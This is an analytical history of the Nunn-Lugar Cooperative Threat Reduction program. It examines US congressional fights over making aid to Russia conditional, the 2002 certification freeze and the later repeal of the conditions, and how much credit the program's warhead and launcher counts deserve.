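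Dellums attacked the conditions that nobody could verify. He argued that a country with a pharmaceutical industry can hide biological weapons work inside it, and that no president could be certain that Russia was telling Cuba nothing. Skelton said the amendment demanded things of the president that were "absolutely impossible for him to certify".

This criticism was correct, but it missed the more certain reason the money would have stopped. The president had to certify that Russia met every condition, and Russia was openly failing several. It had just tested a new missile, and Hunter said it was selling nuclear reactors to Iran. Solomon himself told the House that Russia was engaged in all the weapons activities he had listed. By his own account, his amendment would have cut off the money immediately, until Russia changed several policies.

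Both supporters and opponents of Solomon's amendment made inaccurate claims. Cox, a supporter, said that Russia had twice as many troops on Lithuania's soil, in Kaliningrad, as the United States had in all of Europe, but Kaliningrad belongs to Russia, as the amendment's text made clear. Hamilton, an opponent, exaggerated when he said that the amendment would stop the program from completing the removal of nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Solomon had exempted both countries and said that 40 percent of the money would continue.

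The timing also hurt the amendment. Russia was to hold a presidential election the next month, and Yeltsin's main opponent was Gennady Zyuganov, a Communist. Richard Gephardt of Missouri, the leader of the House Democrats, asked how it could help the United States to back away from joint disarmament just as Russians were deciding whether to return to communism. Solomon answered that the reformers had already lost power and that Russia's policies had become hostile under Yeltsin. Cox saw the election as a reason to support the amendment, since a Communist victory would put the aid in the hands of a much less friendly government.

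The amendment's supporters appeared to have won the voice vote, the chairman announced, but Dellums demanded a recorded vote and the amendment failed by 202 to 220. Norman Sisisky, a Virginia Democrat who said he had voted for such limits before, reluctantly opposed this one. He agreed with nearly everything Solomon said about Russia but warned that the amendment was "veto bait" that put the rest of the defense bill at risk. Taylor had also supported Solomon in the past and wanted him to remove the demands he knew Russia would refuse. Dornan's single condition had won 42 more votes a year earlier, so the length of Solomon's list probably cost him support, though the election may have mattered as much.

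### Whether linkage could change Russia's conduct

Supporters of linkage hoped that the threat of losing money would persuade Russia to behave differently. For this to work, Russia has to value the help more than the conduct it would give up. Let v stand for what the help is worth to Russia and c for the cost to Russia of meeting a condition. Russia should comply with a single condition if v is at least as large as c. With ten conditions that it must meet together, it should comply only if

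v ≥ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀

Suppose Russia values the help at 60 and would lose 10 by meeting each condition. It would accept any six conditions to keep the help. If the donor insists on all ten, Russia would lose 100 to gain 60, so it does better to refuse them all. The donor then gets neither a change in conduct nor any dismantling. A long list can therefore achieve less than a short one, and Russia gets no reward for meeting nine of the ten conditions.

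Opponents said the sums were too small to secure even a short list of conditions. The Congressional Research Service reports their view that about $400 million a year for all recipients gave the United States little leverage, and that Russia would give up the aid if it thought the conditions conflicted with its security needs. Solomon's own figures support them, since a government that had found billions of dollars for the war in Chechnya was unlikely to end it for $200 million a year. Russia was more likely to accept smaller demands. At Mayak, it accepted a ceiling on the American contribution after Congress had frozen money for the storage facility. That condition concerned the project itself and did not require Russia to change its foreign policy.

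The second objection was that the United States would hurt itself by carrying out the threat. In a letter that Dellums read to the House, Defense Secretary Perry wrote that he shared the concerns about Russia's behavior but that shutting down the program "would severely damage our security". Skaggs predicted that within a year or two the same members would ask for more defense spending because the Russian threat had not shrunk. Dellums did not dispute that the other issues mattered but thought Congress should raise them elsewhere, because linking them to the program "cuts off our noses to spite our face".

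How much a cutoff would hurt each side depended, as fungibility did, on whether Russia would otherwise have paid for the project itself. If so, a cutoff would force Russia to find the money, and the United States would lose little dismantling. For work Russia would never have funded, a cutoff would hurt it very little and leave the weapons intact. The threat was therefore most useful for work such as the START I cuts, which Russia was already making by itself. It was least useful for chemical weapons destruction, yet Congress attached its condition on biological weapons to that funding. The House considered the chemical plant a low priority, so the freeze may have been easy to agree on, but it gave Russia little reason to open its laboratories.

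Supporters of linkage also had an argument that did not depend on leverage. Spence said the president's certifications sent Moscow the wrong signal and might encourage violations. If Washington keeps declaring that Russia is committed to a treaty while its own officials suspect a breach, Russia may conclude that breaches have no consequences. This is a good argument for honest reports but a weaker one for cutting off the money, because the president can report a violation and continue the program, as the "in fact" statement already allowed. Stricter conditions with no waiver might even make the certifications less honest, since a president who wanted to save the program would have to exaggerate Russia's commitment even more.

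Finally, some members defended the amendment as a starting point for negotiation. Hunter assured the House that some money would remain "when the smoke clears". Solomon suggested that the conference committee could pick out the most important of his conditions, but warned that it would not discuss any of them if the House voted no. This was believable because a conference had already reduced Dornan's amendment from a total freeze to a limit on $60 million. Murtha also wanted the conference to add restrictions, but only ones that a president could meet.

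Members who voted for the amendment as an opening bid were relying on the Senate to remove most of it, and on their own conferees to let that happen, because otherwise the bid could become law. Russia could also learn very little from it about what the United States wanted most. A government that faces ten demands, and hears the sponsor say he may drop some of them, has good reason to wait before conceding anything.

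### Narrower proposals

In 1997 Solomon and Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to the fiscal 1998 defense bill with a single condition, which linked the program to Russia's planned sale of short-range missiles to China. The amendment failed 206 to 215, half the margin of the year before.

Rohrabacher explained his concern in June 1997, when he offered a separate amendment to a foreign relations bill. He said Russia had developed a supersonic, sea-skimming cruise missile to attack American cruisers and aircraft carriers, and now proposed to transfer it to China while receiving $95 million in American foreign aid. Jane Harman, a California Democrat, replied that cutting the aid would encourage such transfers rather than prevent them (Congressional Record, *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1998 and 1999*, 1997).

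A condition about one sale was easier to verify than most of Solomon's ten, and Russia could have met it without changing the rest of its foreign policy. But it risked disrupting the destruction of missiles built to hit American cities in order to stop the sale of missiles that threatened American ships. Whether that risk was worth taking depended on how likely Russia was to give up the sale, and Russia would have had to weigh American help against what China was paying.

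Congress was more willing to tighten conditions when they related to the work being funded and gave the president an alternative to meeting them. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona wanted to block all of the program's money for Russia in fiscal 1998 until the two countries had settled every dispute over their chemical weapons agreements. The administration objected that destroying Russia's chemical weapons was in America's interest, and the final law required only "substantial progress". For fiscal 1999 Congress froze the money for chemical weapons work in Russia until the president certified either that Russia was making progress under the agreements and had declared its chemical weapons fully and accurately, or that stopping the work could undermine American national security. In July 1999 Clinton authorized the secretary of defense to make the national security certification.

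The six conditions of 1991 still offered no such alternative. An administration unwilling to vouch for Russia's commitment had to stop the aid, as the Bush administration found when it refused to certify Russia in 2002.

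## What happened when the president refused to certify Russia

In early April 2002 the White House told Moscow that President George W. Bush could not certify Russia's commitment to its agreements on chemical and biological weapons. No president had refused to certify Russia before. Belarus had already lost its funding under the certification conditions, but this was the first time they had stopped new work in a country that still had nuclear weapons.

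### Why Bush would not certify Russia

The Bush administration carried out its first certification review early in 2002. Bleek (2002), in *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*, reported a senior State Department official's reasons for the refusal. According to the official, Russia had allowed Americans little access to its military biological sites and might still be able to make germ weapons. People from the old offensive program still held important defense posts, and Russia had not agreed to high-level talks on the subject. The official also doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons and said it had no satisfactory plan for destroying them. Russia had submitted a plan to the Chemical Weapons Convention's governing body the previous September, but American officials seem to have thought it inadequate.

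According to Woolf (2002), in *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*, the administration questioned only Russia's commitment to sharing information. It did not accuse Russia of breaking a treaty, but its doubts were enough to withhold a certification of commitment. Clinton's officials had certified Russia despite similar worries. Elisa Harris, who had worked on nonproliferation at Clinton's National Security Council, told Bleek that all the relevant agencies had judged President Yeltsin and his government to be committed. The Congressional Research Service found that the two administrations had drawn opposite conclusions from the same information. The requirement was worded loosely enough for Clinton to certify Russia and for a more skeptical president to refuse without new evidence.

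Carnegie Endowment's *Russian Compliance* (2002) criticized the administration for skipping the treaties' procedures, which include a right to demand inspections, and for not telling Russia which issues to resolve. Alexander Yakovenko, a spokesman for the Russian foreign ministry, likewise complained that Washington had offered no "concrete facts", and accused it of trying to distract attention from its own opposition to a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Yakovenko had an obvious interest in changing the subject, but Carnegie's criticism was serious. American officials said they wanted to send Russia "a message", but if Russia did not know what would restore its certification, the refusal was more a protest than a demand it could meet.

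### Why Bush asked for a waiver

The administration hoped to keep pressing Moscow about its laboratories by withholding certification, but it did not want to stop new spending in Russia on a program that its own review had found cost-effective. On March 21, about two weeks before it told Russia of the refusal, it asked Congress for authority to waive the conditions when the president considered a waiver important to national security.

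The request weakened any threat the refusal carried, because Russia could see that the White House was already looking for a way to resume the work. Officials kept some pressure on Russia by declining to promise that Bush would use a waiver if he got one. They may also have disagreed among themselves. According to congressional sources quoted by Digges (2003), Pentagon leaders opposed any waiver, while Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, phoned members of Congress to ask for a permanent one.

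Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, seemed content to let the money stop. He wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell that it made no sense to help Russia meet its obligations if Moscow was pursuing banned weapons "with freed-up Russian funds". By this fungibility argument, the freeze was worthwhile even if Russia never changed its behavior.

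### The two freezes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2002 | Clinton's last certification of Russia runs out |
| March 21 | The administration asks Congress for a waiver |
| Early April | The White House tells Moscow that it cannot certify Russia |
| April 16 | The freeze on new contracts begins, by Lugar's account |
| August 7 | Bush signs a temporary waiver |
| September 30 | The temporary waiver expires, and a second freeze begins the next day |
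| December 2 | A three-year waiver authority becomes law |
| January 10, 2003 | Bush signs the first waiver under it |

Congress approved the temporary waiver on July 24 as part of an emergency spending bill. The waiver expired at the end of the fiscal year, which left the program less than two months to commit the money.

The second freeze had little to do with Russia. The Senate wanted the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2003 to give the president a permanent waiver, and the House wanted one with a time limit. Lugar's spokesman, Andy Fisher, told Digges (2002) that Congress was not dealing with the bill because so many members were away campaigning for the November elections, and that no new projects could begin in the meantime. After the elections, the conference committee settled on a waiver authority for fiscal 2003 through 2005.

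Even then the president had to justify a waiver each year. The U.S. Code required him to tell Congress what prevented him from certifying the country, why the waiver was important to national security, and how he planned to promote the country's commitment and compliance. Bush did not sign the first of these waivers until January.

Lugar later told the Senate that the first freeze lasted until August 9 and the second lasted six more weeks, until Congress acted. But Kucia (2002), in *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*, reported that the new fiscal year's money was unavailable until Bush signed the waiver, so the second freeze lasted more than three months. Together the two freezes lasted about seven months, or eight by Digges's count.

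Congress was more cautious about waiving the separate conditions on the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye. It let the president waive them for one year at a time, first in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2003 and then in the authorization acts for 2004 and 2005. Members still doubted that Russia had declared its whole chemical stockpile. Representative John Spratt replied that there was "nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks", whether or not the declaration was complete. He was right about the declared shells, since leaving them in storage would not help anyone find hidden ones. Hidden shells would be a reason for more inspections.

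In January 2003 Bush signed a waiver for Shchuch'ye along with the general one. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms* put the total released at $466 million. Of this, $416 million was the program's fiscal 2003 budget, and $50 million was money for the plant from the year before.

### What stopped and what continued

Existing projects could keep spending money the government had already committed to them, but they could not receive new funds, and no new project could start. A State Department official told Bleek that the refusal had curtailed relatively few programs so far, but that the number was "increasing daily as current contracts expire". By August, according to Digges (2002), the refusal had shut down roughly a third of the Pentagon's activities under the program.

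The refusal also blocked new money for the State Department's work on export controls and border security, and for the science centers. The Energy Department's programs to secure nuclear material continued because no similar condition applied to them. This exemption limited the damage, though it is hard to justify in principle, since Russia's commitment to its treaties did not depend on which department was paying.

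Lugar gave the Senate a list of the projects that the first freeze had delayed, which the Congressional Record printed in July 2005:

- better security at ten nuclear weapons storage sites;
- the dismantling of two strategic missile submarines;
- the elimination of 30 submarine-launched missiles;
- the dismantling of SS-24 missiles carried on trains and SS-25 missiles carried on trucks, along with their launchers.

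The delays at the storage sites were probably the most serious loss for the United States. Russia had scrapped many missiles and launchers at its own expense, so a delay in American help might have slowed that work without stopping it, but poorly guarded warheads were a danger every day. Digges adds that the freeze held up training to make the guards more reliable, as well as a visit by American officials to check the plutonium store at Mayak. That inspection was postponed even though the United States had withheld certification partly because Russia was too secretive.

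The refusal also came at an awkward time. In May, Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed both countries to deep cuts in their deployed long-range warheads. Orders for the dismantling work had begun to reach the Pentagon a few days before the summit, but the program could not sign contracts for it.

Estimates of how much money the August waiver released vary. Boyd (2002), in *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*, put the total at more than $300 million. A congressional aide told Digges that the waiver released about $450 million at the Pentagon and $70 million at the State Department. The aide's Pentagon figure exceeds the program's entire fiscal 2002 budget of $403 million, so it either included money from earlier years or was too high.

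### Whether Russia changed its conduct

There is very little evidence that the freeze made Russia more open. The best evidence comes from a smallpox conference in Lyon in August 2002, where Russian scientists discussed a 1971 outbreak in Aralsk, Kazakhstan. A report by the Monterey Institute of International Studies had traced the outbreak to a Soviet germ weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Officials at the conference saw the Russians' willingness to talk as progress. But the Russians maintained that the outbreak was natural and said they had destroyed the tissue samples that might have shown its cause. A congressional aide denied that the discussion had anything to do with Bush's decision to sign the waiver that week.

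The original complaints lasted much longer than the freeze. In June 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, wrote to Lugar that the administration would keep pressing Russia to account for its chemical weapons and to be more open about its biological program. Lugar told the Senate the next month that four biological sites in Russia were still closed to Americans. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service reported that Russia had still not provided complete information about its biological weapons complex, or full access to it. Russia did spend far more on destroying chemical weapons in these years, but its economy was recovering and other countries were helping, so it is hard to credit the freeze with the increase.

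The result fits what opponents of linkage had predicted, that the program was too small to buy concessions on security. Russia also lost little at first because existing contracts continued, and it had good reason to expect the rest of the funding to resume.

A supporter of linkage could fairly reply that the United States never carried out the threat properly. A freeze of a few months, by a government that had already asked for a way out, is little evidence of what a long one would have achieved. But a longer freeze would also have further delayed the improvements to the storage sites. A binding condition gives a donor leverage only if the donor can bear the cutoff longer than the recipient can. The Bush administration had looked for a way out before the freeze began to hurt, and Russia could reasonably expect future administrations to do the same.

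In refusing to certify Russia, the president stated American doubts more frankly than Clinton had in his certifications. The waiver then allowed a president to report that Russia was falling short without ending the work. It also weakened the conditions, since Russia could fail them every year and still receive help as long as the president waived them.

Lugar thought that cooperation gained more access than pressure did. On one of his trips, Russian officials invited him to Sevmash, the shipyard where they kept their giant Typhoon submarines. By his account, no American had been invited there before. They later sent him a photograph of himself in front of a Typhoon, which he said gave American officials their best view of one in some time. But when he tried to visit a biological site, Russian officials told him that his Air Force plane could take off but would not be able to land. They later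 relented, but only partly.

### The 2005 debate

The three-year waiver authority was due to expire on September 30, 2005. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to make it permanent. Lugar went further on July 21, offering an amendment to repeal the six general conditions and the separate ones for Shchuch'ye.

Lugar's main complaint was that officials spent a great deal of time each year deciding whether destroying these weapons served American security, when the answer was always going to be yes. Before the government could say so, staff at the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies had to assess Russia against every condition. Lugar said this took "thousands of bureaucratic hours," though later in the same speech he said hundreds. He wanted these people to look for hidden weapons and smuggling networks instead. But the delays worried him more. In some years,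 he said, the program could not use its money until more than half the fiscal year had passed.

Carl Levin of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that nobody could honestly certify some of the conditions. To judge whether a country had given up all excessive military modernization, an official would have to review its entire defense budget, much of which might be secret. He also pointed out that the United States was partly responsible for the dispute over Russia's chemical declaration. The two governments could not agree on how to verify it, in part because Washington would not open some of its own sites to Russian inspectors.

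Lugar's most vivid example was Albania, which in 2004 had revealed 16 tons of chemical weapons in the mountains outside its capital. It took about 60 days to collect the signatures needed to start work on them. The example was weaker than it sounded because the delay came from a separate rule on using the program's money outside the former Soviet Union, and the committee's bill already simplified that rule.

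Three Republican senators spoke against the amendment. John Warner of Virginia, the committee's chairman, had helped write the 1993 version of the conditions. He said taxpayers had never fully understood why money needed for schools and medical care at home should go to countries that might have found the funds themselves. The conditions, he said, reassured them and gave Congress "leverage to get reciprocal actions". He added that Congress had agreed to resume funding for Shchuch'ye only because conditions were attached. This was his best point, because a condition that wins over reluctant members can be worth having even if the recipient ignores it, though it is less useful if it later stops the work those members agreed to fund.

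Jon Kyl of Arizona called the amendment "a solution in search of a problem", since a permanent waiver would prevent another freeze. He was largely right about the freeze, but he also wrongly told the Senate that the president would no longer have to wait for the bureaucracy to prepare its reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *President Gains Permanent CTR Waiver Power*, the president still had to explain each year why he could not certify a country and justify the waiver on national security grounds.

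John Cornyn of Texas argued that even when a president waived the conditions, Congress at least knew that somebody had assessed Russia's good faith. This justifies asking for a report, but not making the money depend on it. Congress had already required reports without holding up the program's money. The law that created the three-year waiver authority also required yearly reports, through 2009, on Russian exports that might help Iran and other countries acquire advanced weapons.

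Both sides quoted Rice's letter, which said the administration supported repeal but would also accept a permanent waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the administration regarded the combination of conditions and waivers as essential for encouraging Russia to be more open, and believed it let the president hold Russia to a high standard while deciding each year whether to make an exception.

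The Senate adopted Lugar's amendment by 78 votes to 19, with only Republicans opposed. The House had voted only to extend the temporary waiver authority. Members who wanted to limit the president's power argued that Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran, its new weapons and its treaty violations could endanger Americans more than the old weapons the program was securing. A time limit also gave Congress some leverage over the president, who would have to ask again. But the deadline could arrive while Congress was busy with something else, as it had in 2002.

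The conference committee dropped the repeal and made the waiver authority permanent. The change became law on January 6, 2006, more than three months after the old authority had expired. Lugar had warned of such a gap, but it is unclear how much work this one delayed.

### The repeal of 2007

The Senate voted for repeal again in its fiscal 2007 defense bill, and the House again refused. In January 2007, after Democrats won control of both chambers, a new Senate bill, U.S. Congress (2007), proposed to repeal the six conditions and the Shchuch'ye list. This time the House agreed to end the certification requirements.

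Congress repealed the certification requirement in a law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission and took effect on August 3, 2007. Section 1811 struck the requirement from the 1993 act, according to the U.S. Code, and repealed the matching provision of the original law, according to the text of the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991). The defense authorization act for fiscal 2008, which the Congressional Research Service credits with the repeal, passed after the six conditions were gone and removed only what was left of the section that had contained them.

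The 1993 act kept one general test. The president could run a program only to the extent that he determined it would "directly contribute to the national security interests of the United States". He no longer had to certify the recipient's treaty compliance, military plans or human rights record.

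## What supporters could show for the money

For over a decade before Congress repealed the certification requirement, supporters used numbers to argue that the program made Americans safer. In the House debate of May 1996, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), Dellums read from a letter by Defense Secretary Perry. Perry credited the program with "critical support" for removing more than 3,800 nuclear warheads from deployment, eliminating more than 800 launchers, and secretly moving 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to safe storage in the United States.

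### What the 1996 figures counted

Removing a warhead from deployment means taking it off its missile or away from its bomber. Its owner can put it back as long as a suitable missile or bomber remains. Destroying a launcher is harder to reverse. Launchers include heavy bombers, missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which crews blow up or cut apart. Removing a warhead is therefore most useful when its launcher is also destroyed. Removal alone does little to prevent theft, since a warhead on a train or in a poorly guarded store may be easier to steal than one on a missile in its silo.

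Solomon complained that no warhead had been destroyed, and it was true that the program had not paid to destroy any. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration answered that it "never set out to dismantle warheads directly" and that the goal was to help with the transportation, storage, safeguarding and destruction of weapons. The reply was awkward because that goal included destruction. A simpler answer would have been that Russia had refused help with its warheads.

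Supporters have sometimes counted weapons that were sent to Russia as destroyed. *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022), a sympathetic fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, credits the program with destroying all the missiles and warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. But Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, as *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) explains, and it also gave Russia some of its missiles and bombers in return for debt relief.

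Skaggs told the House that the program had removed more than 3,000 warheads in Russia alone, and Dellums agreed with him. That figure is very unlikely to be right, because Ukraine had held about 1,900 strategic warheads and Kazakhstan had more than 100 silos for the ten-warhead SS-18s. Those two countries probably accounted for most of the 3,800 warheads.

The removal of the uranium is the easiest result to confirm, because the material left Kazakhstan and reached Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But GAO did not regard the operation, called Project Sapphire, as part of the program, although the Defense Department used some of the program's money for its share of the cost, which it divided with the State and Energy Departments. GAO agreed that the removal was a critical step, but considered it a unique response to one danger, not a sign of progress in securing nuclear material elsewhere.

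### The count in 2013

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that runs the program, published its results in scorecards. The table shows part of the last one, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers results through May 2013. The final column compares these results with the starting stocks, which are those of the former Soviet Union and Albania in about 1994.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target | Share of stock |
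|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% | 63% |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76% | 60% |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 55% | 45% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% | 67% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% | 69% |
| Chemical agent destroyed (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 | 75% | 10% |

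The agency reported only the share of its own targets that it had met, which made some results look better than they were. It had reached 75 percent of its target for chemical weapons, but that was only a tenth of the declared stock. Its target for bombers, which it had met in full, left out 78 of the original 233.

The warhead count had already reached 3,800 by May 1996, half its 2013 total. Yet by May 1995 the program had paid out only $177 million, about 6 percent of what it would spend by 2003. Either a small amount of early help achieved a great deal, or the promise of more help did, or much of this would have happened anyway.

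### How much the help caused

In 1995, GAO tried to separate what American aid had achieved from what had only happened during the program. It found that the aid's "specific material impact", meaning its actual use to secure or eliminate weapons, had so far been limited. Several large projects had barely started, and aid had begun to arrive only in mid-1993. The Pentagon's list of roughly 630 launchers and bombers eliminated since the Soviet collapse included the more than 400 that Russia had scrapped without help. Those early cuts also make up about half of the 800 in Perry's letter.

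The Pentagon disputed the finding but weakened its case with poorly supported claims. It pointed out that the former Soviet states had deactivated missiles carrying 2,825 warheads, but didn't show how many of these involved American equipment. It also said Russia was "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but GAO found that the shears had not cut up any aircraft and were not due to start until July. The Pentagon was more convincing about the armored blankets, which Russian officials said had protected 600 warheads on their way out of Ukraine.

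The Pentagon and the State Department complained that GAO had ignored the program's political effect. They argued that the promise of help had persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons. GAO did not deny this, but said that Congress had asked it about the material effect.

Very little dismantling aid had reached Kazakhstan or Belarus. By April 1995 Russia had removed every warhead from Kazakhstan, where the program had spent less than $50,000 on dismantling. Russia had also withdrawn more than 45 missiles from Belarus, where the program had spent nothing on dismantling. If the program deserves much credit for these withdrawals, it must be for the promise of aid. But Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018) write in *Denuclearization Again?* that neither country needed much persuading. They say Belarus went along with the American wish for a single nuclear successor state, and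 Kazakhstan did so after a short hesitation.

### Ukraine's decision

Ukraine is a better test of the promise because it held out longer and bargained harder. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, recalls that Ukrainian officials wanted answers to four questions. What would protect Ukraine once the weapons were gone? Who would pay Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads? Who would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers? Where and under what conditions would all this happen?

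In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a statement under which Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia for elimination and receive reactor fuel made from an equivalent amount of uranium. The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. The United States would also help pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers. It promised at least $175 million and had notified Congress of almost $400 million by April 1996, according to the Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*.

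The program's money therefore addressed one of the four questions, and there are good reasons to think it mattered. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and its parliament had just attached so many conditions to START I that both Washington and Moscow rejected the ratification. Some deputies wanted to keep the 46 modern SS-24 missiles that Ukraine had built itself. An offer to pay for dismantling removed one reason for delay and gave the government something to show these deputies.

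But Ukraine had many other reasons to disarm. It had declared in July 1990, before the program existed, that it intended to be free of nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Budjeryn and Sinovets found that hardly anyone in Ukraine spoke of the weapons as a deterrent. Its leaders mostly wanted fair compensation and recognition as an equal heir to the Soviet Union. They also feared that keeping the weapons would lead to sanctions and the loss of Russian fuel for their power stations. Robin Möser, another contributor to the 2025 discussion, argues that Ukrainian leaders never seriously questioned whether to disarm, only how and when.

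This may be too confident, since Budjeryn and Sinovets also write that in mid-1993 the outcome seemed far from certain. Ukraine had the engineers and factories to build up a nuclear force, and its own scientists estimated in 1993 that it could enrich uranium within five to seven years. Still, the American money probably did more to speed up Ukraine's disarmament than to cause the decision.

American aid did much more to help Ukraine destroy its missiles and silos than to help it remove its warheads. Ukraine could send the warheads to Russia by train with fairly modest help, and early American deliveries of cranes, vehicles, fuel, tires and batteries seem to have made this easier. The last strategic warheads left by June 1996. Destroying the missiles and silos was far harder, and Ukraine's dependence on American help for this work is well documented. Ukraine had no plant for draining the liquid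 fuel from its SS-19s, and the American program planned to spend more than $30 million on one.

Some of Ukraine's stated needs were less urgent than they sounded. Officials asked for help housing discharged officers, who needed 6,000 homes. The Pentagon planned to provide 428, yet the warheads left on schedule. In 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk sought American money for a plant in Ukraine to dismantle warheads, but Sinovets points out that such a plant could also have been used to rebuild them. A donor that judged its success only by the number of warheads dismantled might still have paid for it.

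Ukraine's disarmament removed weapons that could have struck American cities, and it cost the West little. The cost was low partly because Ukraine took a risk that did not appear in any American budget. It accepted security assurances that Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022. Budjeryn and Sinovets reported that after the first invasion almost half of Ukrainians supported becoming a nuclear state again, and concluded that similar deals would cost much more in future.

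### The comparison with nuclear forces

Supporters often compared the program's cost with the cost of the nuclear forces that deterred the same threat. The program usually cost $400 million a year, about 5 percent of the Pentagon's estimate for running its strategic offensive forces.

Both sums are accurate, but the United States paid both. The program saved money only if the smaller Soviet arsenal allowed the Pentagon to spend less on its own forces, and START I required the United States to cut those forces anyway. American forces also deterred an attack with the thousands of weapons that Russia kept, which the program did nothing about. The comparison shows that the program was affordable, but it does not show that the program could replace deterrence.

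It also leaves out the other departments. GAO reported that by March 2000 Congress had authorized more than $4.7 billion for this kind of work across the Defense, Energy and State Departments. The Pentagon's program accounted for about $3.6 billion of that.

The largest omission is the question of what the help caused. Let T stand for the money spent, N for the number of warheads deactivated, and a for the share of them that would have stayed in service without the help. The cost of each extra warhead removed is then

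T ÷ (a × N)

By May 2003 the program had spent $2.86 billion, and by the end of that year it had counted about 6,250 warheads removed. If the help caused every removal, each cost about $460,000. If it caused half of them, each cost about $915,000, and if it caused a tenth, about $4.6 million. These figures are too high in one respect, because much of the money went to chemical weapons, storage and scientists. But the result depends far more on the share of removals that the help caused, which nobody measured.

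### Winning votes

Supporters needed more than results to defend the program against the charge that it was a gift to Moscow. Kennedy complained in 1996 that some members were trying to portray them as "soft on communism". This was hard to do because the program had a sponsor from each party. Skelton told the House that he took "a back seat to no one" on national defense and that the same was true of Nunn and Lugar.

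*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) examines how the program's founders won over the Senate in November 1991, after Nunn's first attempt with Aspin had failed. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had led a study of the Soviet arsenal with funding from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. He briefed Nunn and Lugar, and then a larger group of senators. Soskis reports that the briefing convinced many of the senators, and that several who had voted against the first plan changed their votes. The claim about changed votes is doubtful, because Nunn had taken the first plan out of the defense bill before the Senate could vote on it.

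Soskis was investigating how much private foundations had achieved, and he relied heavily on accounts by the foundations and the people involved, which tend to give experts a leading role. He acknowledges that Nunn was already worried about Soviet weapons and might have passed a similar law without the study, though probably not as fast. He also cites a dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani that gives more credit to the Soviet officials who came to Washington to ask for help. The briefing probably changed some minds, but the narrower plan and the truce between the parties had also made it much easier to vote yes.

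Perry's letter let members defend their support for the program as a military judgment. Murtha, who had at first been very concerned about the program, said that everything he had seen from Perry showed it was working. But Perry was not neutral. He and Carter, who became an assistant secretary of defense, were among the experts whose research the foundations had funded before they joined the Clinton administration and ran the program.

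Supporters also stressed that the money went to American companies, but this did not give the program a large constituency of American workers. By May 1995, the defense conversion projects had created 93 jobs for Americans and 1,475 for workers in the former Soviet defense industry. Contracts with American companies may have helped the program, but they did not protect the parts that members of Congress disliked. The defense conversion projects relied on American firms as partners, yet they were among the first that Congress banned.

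The scorecard was probably more useful, because it gave supporters regular good news about a slow, technical program. Lugar (2005), in *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004*, announced 312 warheads for the year and 6,564 since 1991. His Senate website, in *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, later put the total at 7,527. Voters could easily understand these numbers, but they included weapons that Russia would have retired anyway, and they didn't measure whether the program had prevented a theft. For security work, the scorecard could only count activity, such as 616 train shipments of warheads and improvements at 24 storage sites, whether or not anyone would have tried to rob those sites.

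### The terrorism argument

In March 1995 a Japanese cult released poison gas on the Tokyo subway and injured more than 5,500 people. Fifteen months later Nunn, Lugar and Domenici proposed expanding the program, according to the debate in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996). Their amendment would improve security for weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union, strengthen border controls there and in the United States, and train American police and rescue workers to respond to an attack. The cosponsors included Joseph Biden, a Democrat, and the Republicans Phil Gramm and Orrin Hatch.

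Solomon could describe the destruction of a silo as a favor to Russia, but training firefighters in American cities was harder to describe that way. Nancy Kassebaum, a Kansas Republican, called an attack by terrorists or other rogue groups the greatest single threat to American soil. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, cited the Tokyo attack. The Senate passed the amendment, which added $94 million to the Defense and Energy budgets, and the House accepted the increase only weeks after coming within 18 votes of cutting off new spending in Russia.

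The attack was good evidence that a small group would use such weapons, but not that it needed Soviet material to do so. John Glenn of Ohio supported the amendment but warned that stories of "loose nukes" flowing out of Russia "make for great speeches" but were too simple. He noted that GAO had repeatedly found that the United States could not reliably track the nuclear material it had exported.

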